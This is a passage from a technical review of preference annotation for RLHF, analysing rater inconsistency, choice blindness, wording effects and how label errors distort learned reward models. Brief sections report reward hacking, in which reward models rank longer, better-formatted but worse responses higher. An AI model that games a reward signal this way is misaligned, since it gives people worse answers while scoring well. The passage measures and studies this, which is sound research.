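Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency rate for each person in PRISM, and the median was 56.4%. This is higher than the pooled rate, apparently because the median comes from the 43,933 pairs used in the appendix's robustness checks, while the pooled rate comes from 683 pairs. In the larger pool, 54.9% of pairs differ by at least 15 points.

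The size of the pool suggests that most of its pairs are scores for different models' responses to the same message. Four responses to an opening message form six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt. Some conversations had fewer than four responses, which would bring the total down towards 44,000. If so, a gap of 15 points would often mean that the person found one response better than another, which is what the slider was meant to record.

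In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues varied how similar two prompts had to be to count as a match. If the gaps came from instability, stricter matching should have reduced them, because it leaves fewer real differences between the items. The rate hardly changed, from 54.0% with loose matching to 54.8% when the prompts had to be identical, which is consistent with the gaps coming from the responses. The 56.4% should not be read as the share of repeated judgments on which a typical person is inconsistent.

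### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

For the other dataset in the reanalysis, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 user prompts were, rather than AI responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave raters a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and a question about trafficking children as an example of a 100. They chose prompts mostly from the disputed middle of the range.

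Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs, which gave 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 cases (35.7%).

Many of the 240 supposed inconsistencies are sensible distinctions. The researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In one of these pairs, for example, one prompt asks how a named school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Their average ratings were 28 and 51. Across the four pairs, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher 106 times. The researchers expected these answers, which nevertheless make up 44% of the supposed inconsistencies.

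The remaining three pairs give better evidence, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Even here, raters shared some of the difference. On average they scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher, perhaps because "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". If many people react to a phrase in the same way, that is a wording effect, which a retest with unchanged wording would not reveal.

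Large gaps were also much rarer near the bottom of the scale. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6 out of 100, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, which averaged close to 50, 22% of raters did. Largely the same people rated both pairs. Someone who scores a prompt near 0 has little room to score its partner lower, and near 100 there is little room to score it higher.

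### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

This limited room matters for the claim by Ghafouri and colleagues that inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm scores. Besides the 13-point gap between the more and less consistent halves of the PluriHarms raters, they report a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. If inconsistency makes people more permissive, averaging over more raters will not remove the error.

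The measure behind this claim is an inconsistency ratio. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers took the variance of the person's scores across at least five prompts on that theme. They divided it by the variance they would expect from an equally large random selection of the same person's scores:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance of random sets of the same size

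A ratio well below 1 means that the person scored prompts on one theme more similarly than prompts in general, which the researchers read as a sign of a stable view. But the prompts within a theme are different requests, and some are worse than others. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm gets the best possible ratio, 0, while a rater who scores requests for help differently from requests for methods gets a higher one.

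Dividing one variance by the other addresses the simplest version of the objection that strict raters have less room to vary. If a rater uses only half the scale for everything, both variances fall to a quarter of what they would otherwise be, and the ratio doesn't change.

It fails when the squeeze affects only some prompts. In an invented example, two people rate eight prompts on one theme and two harmless prompts that belong to no theme. The strict rater scores each of the eight 40 points higher than the lenient rater, capped at 100.

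| | Eight prompts on the theme | Two harmless prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 0 | 0.60 |
| Strict rater | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0.16 |

The strict rater looks nearly four times as consistent as the other, although neither rater judged anything twice. Scores on the theme bunch near the top of the scale, which lowers their variance, while the harmless prompts keep the overall variance high. Real prompts could also have no theme label, because the researchers kept a label only when three language models agreed on it.

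The example shows that such a correlation can arise without any instability. It doesn't prove that the scale produced the correlation of −0.65, because the effect can be smaller or even reverse with a different mix of prompts. The appendix reports no test of whether the scale was responsible, such as repeating the analysis without the themes where a rater gave mostly top scores, so the scale remains a possible explanation.

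The reported effect of filtering also looks too large. Ghafouri and colleagues write that removing the inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves. Removing the inconsistent half shifts the overall mean by only half that, about 6.6 points.

They also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To measure this, they repeatedly drew groups of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. The published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150, or 18.7%), but only the first count measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

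Some flips would happen with any filter, because many of the prompts are borderline and five people are a small group. The appendix doesn't include a random half of the raters as a baseline. A developer also couldn't easily screen for the trait in advance, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

### Similarity ratings with the sides reversed

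In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how similar two AI responses to the same question were. In the first round, the raters judged overall similarity. A day later, they separately scored similarity of meaning and similarity of form, such as layout and style. In each round, the researchers deliberately showed every rater three pairs a second time, with the sides reversed and at least 12 other items in between.

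The table compares agreement across these repeats with agreement between different raters. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, and it also works for ordered scales.

| Similarity rated | Same score on the repeat | Repeat within one point | Two raters within one point | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.37 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.61 |
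| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.33 |

Raters agreed with themselves better than they agreed with each other. All 24 repeat scores fell within one point of the first score on each of the three qualities. For each quality, the chance of this would be under 2% if a rater's second score were no closer to their first than another rater's score. Meaning had the most exact repeats and the lowest alpha, which would be expected if raters had consistent but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. But with only 24 repeats, the difference between 16 and 19 exact matches could easily be due to chance.

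The raters were also unusually attentive. When Qiu and colleagues mixed in pairs of identical responses, 46 of the raters' 48 scores were the maximum of 5, and the other two were 4s. The raters may also have remembered some of the earlier pairs, since the repeats came in the same session.

Reversing the sides is a weaker test for similarity scores than it would be for preferences, because the order of two responses doesn't change how similar they are. A rater who favours whichever response is on the left can still give the same similarity score both times.

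## Experiments that change the conditions of annotation

A retest keeps the task the same and checks whether the rater's answer changes. Researchers can also change the task, for instance by presenting the rejected response as the rater's own choice, reading the responses aloud or rewording the question. These experiments need only one session, and they can reveal influences that would affect both sessions of a retest equally.

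### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people recruited online each saw 20 pairs of AI responses side by side and picked the better one in each pair. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. On ten of the 20 trials, raters then saw a second page with a single response, described as the one they had picked, and were asked why they had picked it. On four of those ten, it was the response they had rejected.

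The raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and did not object to the other 182 (91%). Language models sorted the written answers by content and were not given information about which swaps the raters had noticed. Wu reports a manual check of the results.

| What the rater wrote | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| A reason that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original choice contained |
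| A reason that fitted the swapped-in response | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped-in response contained |
| A reason too vague to trace | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One rater, comparing answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The rater praised this second answer as specific and accurate, and cited its line about the planet's brightness.

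Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu adapted the design from a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, who asked people to choose between faces and secretly swapped some of the choices. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. In a later study of moral and political attitudes, participants caught between a third and a half of the swaps.

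Nine of Wu's raters objected to none of their four swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, although being asked about it may have made them suspicious. Others may have noticed a swap and assumed that they had clicked the wrong button. Some swaps were also hard to spot, because Wu's filter for similar responses removed only pairs whose texts were about 90% the same.

### Why 91% is not an unreliability rate

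Raters in Wu's experiment chose between the responses only once. The second page didn't change their original choice and showed only one response, so they had nothing to compare it with. They could fail to report the swap just because they remembered the text poorly or were reluctant to complain. A rater who always prefers practical advice could forget within a minute which wording they had chosen, and still pick the practical response every time they saw the pair.

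The written reasons also support this. Excluding objections, 111 of them were specific enough to trace to one response, and 62% of those matched the rater's original choice. Many raters seem to have remembered what they liked without noticing that it was no longer on the page.

Camerer's students rarely changed a choice when they could reconsider it. Wu's result suggests that raters would also confirm many choices they had never made, so developers who check labels with a review page that shows only the "chosen" response will miss most misclicks and software errors.

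Asking for reasons is no better as a check. When annotators didn't notice a swap, they justified the swapped choice as quickly and at the same length as their real choices. Wu also cites Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position.

Wu draws a broader conclusion, that people construct their preferences during the task and that many labels may therefore be unstable. Part of the support is that the 50 raters matched the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of comparisons, but agreement between different raters can be low even when each of them is consistent. Wu lists test-retest stability as a question for future work. Wu also trains reward models with up to 50% of the labels deliberately reversed, but these rates don't come from the human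 experiment.

Retesting Wu's swapped pairs would measure the influence of the swaps along with the rater's own inconsistency. In an earlier study of faces, people's later choices tended to favour the face that a swap had led them to believe they had picked. Retesting only the 16 unswapped pairs per rater would give a cleaner measure of that inconsistency.

### The same responses, read and heard

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, changed the format instead, presenting responses as either text or speech. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had a speech program read the responses in one neutral voice. They recruited 53 people for each format and analysed 48 readers and 46 listeners after excluding those who failed an attention check. Each person judged up to 20 pairs, scoring both responses on PRISM's 100-point slider, then naming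 a winner or declaring a tie. Both groups got the two responses one after the other.

Listeners scored whichever response came second 2.6 points higher on average (95% interval 0.6 to 4.7). This advantage was about half a point larger for readers, a difference well within chance. A shift of this size would seldom overturn a clear preference. When people named a winner, their two scores were on average 42 points apart for readers and 28 for listeners. When people declared a tie, the scores were only three or four points apart, so a 2.6-point shift could determine the label.

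The same extra length raised a response's score by 4.9 points among readers and 3.5 among listeners, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Broukhim and colleagues suggest this is because listeners can't skim a response or see at a glance how long it is.

Average scores didn't drift over the 20 trials, even though people worked faster. According to the fitted trend, readers took about 40% less time on the last pair than on the first, and listeners about a quarter less. Broukhim and colleagues interpret the speedup as growing efficiency rather than falling effort, and consider sessions of up to an hour workable. But the steady average is weak evidence for this, because it could stay the same even if tired raters became more erratic. The experiment also didn't test time pressure, since people set their own pace.

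Different raters agreed poorly on the scores. The ICC for a single rater was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, and the difference between the formats was not significant. For text, about a quarter of the variance in individual scores came from differences between the responses. The rest came from how generous each rater was overall, stable differences in taste, and noise. Comparison labels remove differences in generosity, because the same person judges both responses. Separating taste from noise would take repeat judgments, which this study didn't collect.

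The even lower Krippendorff's alphas for the comparison labels themselves, 0.03 for text and 0.01 for audio, are an artefact of how the labels were recorded. The researchers recorded whether response A or B had won but counterbalanced the order, so two raters' preferences for the same response could receive opposite labels.

### The same winner on 53 prompts out of 100

Broukhim and colleagues also averaged each response's scores over about nine raters in each format and compared which response won. Readers and listeners favoured the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance.

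Noise in the readers' and listeners' averages pulls their agreement towards 50% even if the underlying preferences are identical, so agreement near 50% doesn't establish that reading and listening produce unrelated preferences. Suppose readers and listeners have the same favourite on every prompt, and each group's average matches it 70% of the time. The two averages then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of prompts. If each average were right 62% of the time, they would agree on 53%.

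The averages' ICCs of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio don't rule that out, because they reflect differences among all 200 responses, including the difference between a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another. The winner depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt, which can be much smaller and harder to measure.

In an appendix to the study, the researchers checked this directly on 30 of the prompts by splitting the readers at random into two halves, which picked the same winner only 54% of the time. For listeners, the figure was 56%. Full groups have twice as many raters, and a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed errors suggests that two full groups with identical preferences would agree on about 59% of those prompts. Raters agreed less on these 30 prompts than on the rest, so the expected agreement across all 100 is probably higher. The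 observed 53% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is still consistent with 59%.

The individual judgments provide better evidence that format has an effect. Broukhim and colleagues modelled how strongly each person preferred one response to the other, and the model fitted significantly better when they let the effect of format vary between prompts (p < 0.001). The effect had a standard deviation of 13 points across prompts and no overall direction.

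Of the 100 cases, the one with the largest gap between readers and listeners was a request for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred a response with three facts to one with a single fact, by 82 points to 48. Listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58, and one complained that the longer response had gone off course. The researchers picked this case because of its large gap, so chance has probably exaggerated the difference.

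### Position and response format

Most comparison labels come from screens that show both responses together, where the order effect seems to be small. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people to rank four responses placed in random positions. The favourite was in the last position 28.6% of the time and in each of the others 23% to 24% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect. In the human data used by *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two shuffled responses almost exactly half the time. Order could still affect individual raters, because those who favour the left response would offset those who favour the right.

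The effect of position is hard to interpret when the order of responses isn't shuffled. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions, but notes that stronger models may have written more of the responses in the second position.

The same dataset shows how much the answer format matters. When two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, raters who compared them directly still leaned towards one in 45.5% of cases. The paper's interpretation is that comparisons pick up finer differences than ratings do. Some of these preferences may be real, but others may arise because raters were asked to compare, since most of the tasters in Jeon and colleagues' experiments reported a preference between identical potato chips.

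### Wording, displayed information and purpose

Lambert calls the design of preference interfaces more of an art than a science, because the effect of subtle changes is not well studied. The most systematic experiments are in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Raters compared short paths through a delivery game rather than AI text. They first learned the game's scoring rules, under which a vehicle loses points for moving, gains one point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

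The game separates two standards that a rater might apply. A path that picks up a coin while moving away from the destination earns more points, but a path that heads straight for the destination shows better decisions. The researchers randomly assigned people to a condition that favoured one of the standards or to a control condition. They then tested whether each standard predicted choices better in the condition that favoured it than in the control.

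Displaying the relevant number beside each path had a clear effect for both standards (p < 0.01, with 39 to 43 people in each group), even though no one told the raters to use it. Training people to calculate one of the standards also worked within the same game. In a new game, only people trained on the points standard still followed the standard they were taught significantly more than untrained people did. The researchers suspect that the other standard's harder calculation had worn people out.

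Changing the question had a smaller effect. The neutral version asked which path the person preferred. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards the points standard (p < 0.05), while asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to promote a third standard significantly shifted choices towards good decisions instead.

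These wording results are fragile because each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical test compared the groups pair by pair and treated the labels as independent, although each person supplied about 50 of them. A few people with unusual habits in one group could have created a difference that looked like an effect of the question's wording.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a study of hate-speech labels in which splitting the task over two screens significantly changed the results. The order of the questions also affected them. People may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, used the ultimatum game, in which a player can accept or reject an offered share of some money. Participants who knew they were training an AI rejected unfair offers, even though accepting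 would have earned them more. Neither study asked people to compare AI responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues asked fifteen people to rate the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request in different words. Two participants (about 13%) gave the prompts in at least one pair ratings at least 15 points apart. The mean rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, averaged over the two pairs, and the shift was significant for one pair.

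These numbers are inconsistent. The reported spread implies that one pair's average rating shifted by about 26 points. If 13 of the 15 people changed their ratings by less than 15 points, the average shift could be at most about 25, even if the other two moved across the entire scale and everyone moved in the same direction. The 13% is therefore a poor estimate of how often wording changes a judgment. The survey also had no repeats with the wording unchanged, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their ratings that much anyway.

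### Choosing between a retest and a changed condition

A plain retest can supply that missing baseline. Suppose a rater picks response A 80% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. Two answers under the first wording match 68% of the time, and two under the second match 52%, for an average of 60%. Answers given under different wordings match 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. Most of the mismatches across wordings would have happened without any change of wording. In general, for one rater and one pair,

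average agreement within wordings − agreement across wordings = (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the choice probabilities under the two wordings. Because of the square, a 20-point shift in choices lowers agreement by only 4 points. Comparing the choices directly is far more efficient. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, a researcher would need about 80 independent choices under each wording, but about 2,400 repeated pairs of answers in each condition to detect the fall in agreement.

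Comparing average choices under two wordings can miss opposite reactions that cancel out. If the new wording pushes half the raters 20 points towards A and the other half 20 points towards B, the average stays the same, but agreement across wordings falls. To detect such reactions, the same people must judge the same pairs under both wordings, with some repeats under each.

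## How label errors change the learned reward

A retest doesn't separate two sources of changed answers. Some changes are ordinary wavering, which the Bradley-Terry model needs to estimate the margin between two responses. Others come from flips, where the label records the opposite of what the rater would have chosen on that occasion, because the rater clicked the wrong button, mixed up the two responses or skimmed them. The harm flips do to the reward model depends more on which labels flip than on how many.

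### Random flips shrink the margins

Suppose a rater picks response A with probability p, and every label has the same flip rate e. The recorded label is A if the rater chose A and the label didn't flip, or chose B and it did:

observed rate of A = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With enough labels, the reward model learns the margin that matches the observed rate instead of the true one. For a flip rate of 20%, the formula gives these results:

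| True margin | True rate of A | Observed rate of A | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

Label errors don't change which response in a pair gets the higher learned reward, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. The observed preference rate minus one half equals (1 − 2e) × (p − ½), where e is the share of labels flipped and p is the preference rate without errors. This difference is positive whenever p is above one half. But when 20% of labels flip, the reward margin can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, because even a response that every rater prefers loses 20% of its labels.

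Label errors shrink large margins more than small ones, so the margins no longer add up. If three responses have true scores of 0, 2 and 4, the labels imply a gap of 0.99 between adjacent responses but only 1.32 between the lowest and highest. No assignment of one score per response can match both gaps. If each pair has equally many labels, the best fit places adjacent responses 0.79 apart. The model then predicts a 69% preference between adjacent responses, where the labels show 73%, and 83% between the lowest and highest, where they show 79%.

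A tired rater causes a different distortion. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) separates mislabelling, which is the flip rate above, from uncertainty, which divides every true margin by the same number. If that number is 2, the distances 2, 2 and 4 become 1, 1 and 2. The two smaller distances still add up to the largest, and the only change is that the reward model's scale is halved.

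Flips also make labels less informative. At a flip rate of e, the gap between the observed rate and 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so detecting it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. Im and Li derive the same factor for a family of methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences. They prove that if the model represents the two kinds of example as clearly different, errors stay close to zero until the flip rate gets near 50%.

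Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B fit the theory. They trained the model to accept or reject statements about an AI's dispositions, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. Label errors reduced accuracy less for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer together. The representations of two competent responses to the same prompt are probably also close together.

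### When the size of a margin matters

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the same response with the highest score. This is correct for best-of-N selection, where shrinking the margins between scores does no harm by itself.

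Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to label errors because developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(margin/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a margin of 4 should multiply the odds by 55, but the learned margin of 1.32 multiplies them by only 3.7.

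A developer could compensate by halving β. With a true margin of 2, the odds would then rise by a factor of 7.2, close to the correct 7.4. But with a true margin of 4, they would still rise by a factor of only 14, when the correct factor is about 55.

### Errors that follow the content

Random flips don't change the order in which the reward model ranks responses, because they affect every kind of pair equally. Suppose instead, as an invented example, that raters skim 40% of the pairs. When they skim, they pick the longer response, or choose at random if the lengths are equal. The correct reward is 1 higher for a more useful response than for a less useful one, and doesn't depend on length.

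| Pair | Rate of A with careful reading | Observed rate of A | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more useful, same length | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| A more useful and longer | 73% | 84% | 1.65 |
| A more useful but shorter | 73% | 44% | −0.25 |
| Equally useful, A longer | 50% | 70% | 0.85 |

A reward model that gives one weight to usefulness and one to length, trained on equal numbers of the four kinds of pair, would learn weights of about 0.64 and 0.90 instead of the correct 1 and 0. It would rank a long, less useful response above a short, useful one.

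Skimming changes the label half the time, because in the other half the rater would have chosen the longer response anyway. The overall flip rate is therefore 20%, the same as in the earlier example, where every pair kept its order.

Adding labels makes the error more likely. In the pair where the useful response is shorter, a majority of 11 labels gives the right order about a third of the time, a majority of 101 does so 11% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never does. Pairs with smaller true margins reverse at lower rates of skimming. The order reverses once raters skim 20% of pairs if the margin is 0.5, 32% if it is 1, and 43% if it is 2. The same arithmetic applies if raters who skim pick the friendlier or more confident response instead of the longer one.

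A retest would not reveal the bias from skimming either. When two responses are equally useful but differ in length, skimming raises test-retest agreement from 50% to 58%, which makes the rater look slightly more reliable.

The learned reward can rank responses in the right order even if the flip rate varies. Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, but never on more than half of their judgments. Under that assumption, the better response still gets most of the labels. The learned order can be wrong when raters mislabel some recognisable kind of pair more often than not.

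Some reward models behave as though this had happened. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on a benchmark whose hard items pair a good response with a worse one that is longer and better formatted. The model chose the better response on 33.6% of the hard items and 76.4% of the easy ones. Random label flips could pull both figures towards 50%, but wouldn't push either below it.

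The ordinary model's scores on the hard items correlated with answer length at 0.49. An alternative design, which builds each score from a few non-negative components, reduced this to 0.12. Duan and colleagues added no errors to the labels in this test, so we can't tell how much of the correlation came from careless raters and how much from raters who prefer longer answers.

### Wu's training runs

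Besides testing whether people notice a swapped choice, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (2 billion), on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF with 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels reversed at random. Wu repeated each condition with three to five random seeds and tested the models on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

According to a fitted curve, flipping 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, and flipping 32.6% halved Gemma's. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It lost 17.4 points and fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels no longer contained any information.

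The flip formula predicts much of this contrast, because accuracy depends only on the order of each pair. Wu presents the contrast as a blind spot in standard evaluation, and a developer who watches only accuracy could still miss a 10% flip rate.

The formula also predicts the percentage of flipped labels at which a margin should halve. This is 25% for a very small true margin, about 20% for a true margin of 2, and lower still for larger ones. DeBERTa's 16.3% would fit a true margin of about 2.7, but Gemma's 32.6% is higher than the formula predicts for any margin. Wu suggests that larger models resist noise better. However, the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate, and each saw the data only once, so they may not have reached the margins that the formula describes.

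The drop in accuracy also understates how many rankings changed, because some changes cancel out. With 10% of the training labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The flips didn't cause all of these changes, since two models trained on unaltered labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

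The models relied more on length as the flip rate rose to 30%. The correlation between length and score grew from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% flips, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu's headline range of 0.16 to 0.39 mixes two kinds of correlation, since 0.39 is a rank correlation.

The models probably prefer long responses because a model needs few labels to learn something as simple as length and many more to learn subtler qualities, which random label flips obscure. The flips themselves don't favour long responses, so they can't have taught the models this preference.

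### Reversing the close pairs

In two further conditions, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing them by margin. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing those with the largest margins changed the ranking of 23%, close to the 20% for random flips at the same rate. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage. If so, rater inconsistency is especially harmful, because raters are least consistent on those pairs.

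But Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which teaches the model a consistent wrong answer. Unstable raters would reverse about half of the labels on near ties, which would pull the margins towards zero, close to their correct value.

The direction of the result is also puzzling, because clear pairs normally carry most of the information about quality. In a simple linear reward model with normally distributed features, the clearest 30% of pairs provide more than half of the training signal towards the right scores. Reversing their labels would invert the scores, while reversing the closest 30% would have little effect. The way Wu measured the margins used to select the pairs may explain the result. Until that is clear, the experiment is weak evidence that inconsistent answers on near ties harm a reward model.

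### Best-of-N selection with corrupted reward models

Wu also checked whether reward models trained on flipped labels choose worse responses. A chatbot generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and the clean reward model then scored the selected responses. The gain over choosing at random fell from 0.335 for the clean model to zero for the model trained with 50% of labels flipped.

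The clean model is a poor standard for judging responses. In the clean condition, it scored responses chosen by itself or by a matching model trained on the same labels, so the scores were bound to be favorable. It also reproduces any preference for longer responses in the original labels. The experiment therefore measures how far corrupted models depart from the clean one, and people might judge the same responses differently.

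Every corrupted model also gave its chosen response a higher score when it had more responses to choose from, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. This would happen with any scores, even random ones, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually greater than the highest of four.

### Putting flip rates on a common scale

Some experimenters replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them. Half of the random labels will match the originals, so replacing a share c of the labels amounts to a flip rate of c/2. Wu's 50% flip condition is therefore equivalent to replacing every label. A reward model that is robust to 25% random labels has been shown to be robust to a flip rate of only 12.5%, which turns a true margin of 2 into 1.30. Judging by DeBERTa's results at 10% and 20% flips, the model should lose between 1 and 2.5 points of accuracy at that rate.

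When experimenters flip labels to study the effect of errors, the labels already contain some errors. Some of the flips correct existing errors, so an original error rate of e₁ and a flip rate of e₂ give a combined error rate of e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% gives a combined rate of 32%, and flipping 40% gives 44%. The error rate of a "0% flips" baseline is therefore unknown, and two datasets with the same flip rate may have different total error rates.

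### A loss that allows for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, the reward model can learn the true margins from the flipped labels. Wang and colleagues' corrected loss for doing this looks unfamiliar:

loss = −log [(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = e/(1 − e)

The symbol e is the usual mathematical constant in the exponents and the flip rate in the definition of a. Δ is the model's margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred.

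The formula is equivalent to three steps. First, the logistic function converts the model's margin into a probability p. Next, the flip formula converts p into the rate expected in the labels. The loss is then the negative logarithm of that rate, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

In the earlier example, 72.9% of the labels favoured A. The ordinary loss is lowest when p is 72.9%, which gives a margin of 0.99. The corrected loss is lowest when 0.2 + 0.6 × p equals 72.9%, so p is 88.1% and the margin is 2. The distances between the three responses are again 2, 2 and 4, which single scores fit exactly.

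The correction gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. Suppose the model scores A above B by a margin of 4 and the next label is B. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.98. Under the corrected loss for 20% flips, the magnitude is 0.05, because a flip is the most likely explanation for such a label. The magnitude peaks at 0.33, for labels that contradict the model by a margin of about 0.7.

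Correcting for label errors makes estimates of large margins less precise. A true margin of 4 corresponds to an observed rate of 78.9%, just below the 80% ceiling. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of that rate is 1.3 points. A rate one standard error lower gives a corrected margin of 3.2, while a rate one standard error higher exceeds the ceiling, so the corrected margin would grow without limit.

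Label smoothing, an older remedy, treats each label as, for instance, 80% for the chosen response and 20% for the other. On average, this has the same effect as flipping a fifth of the labels. It discourages extreme scores, but it further shrinks the score margins that label errors have already reduced.

Some developers vary the percentages with the strength of the rater's preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme that runs from 65% for "negligibly better" to 95% for "significantly better", and criticize such numbers as arbitrary. For comparison, participants in the chatbot-memory study repeated their "much better" choices 74% of the time.

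Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the model learn where each rating begins on the scale of margins. A rater who switches from "slightly better" for A to "slightly better" for B then moves only a short way along the scale, whereas a binary loss would treat the switch as a complete reversal.

### Win rates at 0, 20 and 40% flips

Wang and colleagues tested their loss on two small language models and two datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. The chatbot wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. GPT-5 then compared the pick with the chatbot's default response. The table shows how often the pick won.

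| Chatbot and dataset | Loss | 0% added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogues | Ordinary | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| | Corrected | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | Ordinary | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| | Corrected | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, dialogues | Ordinary | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| | Corrected | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, summaries | Ordinary | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
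| | Corrected | 81.5% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

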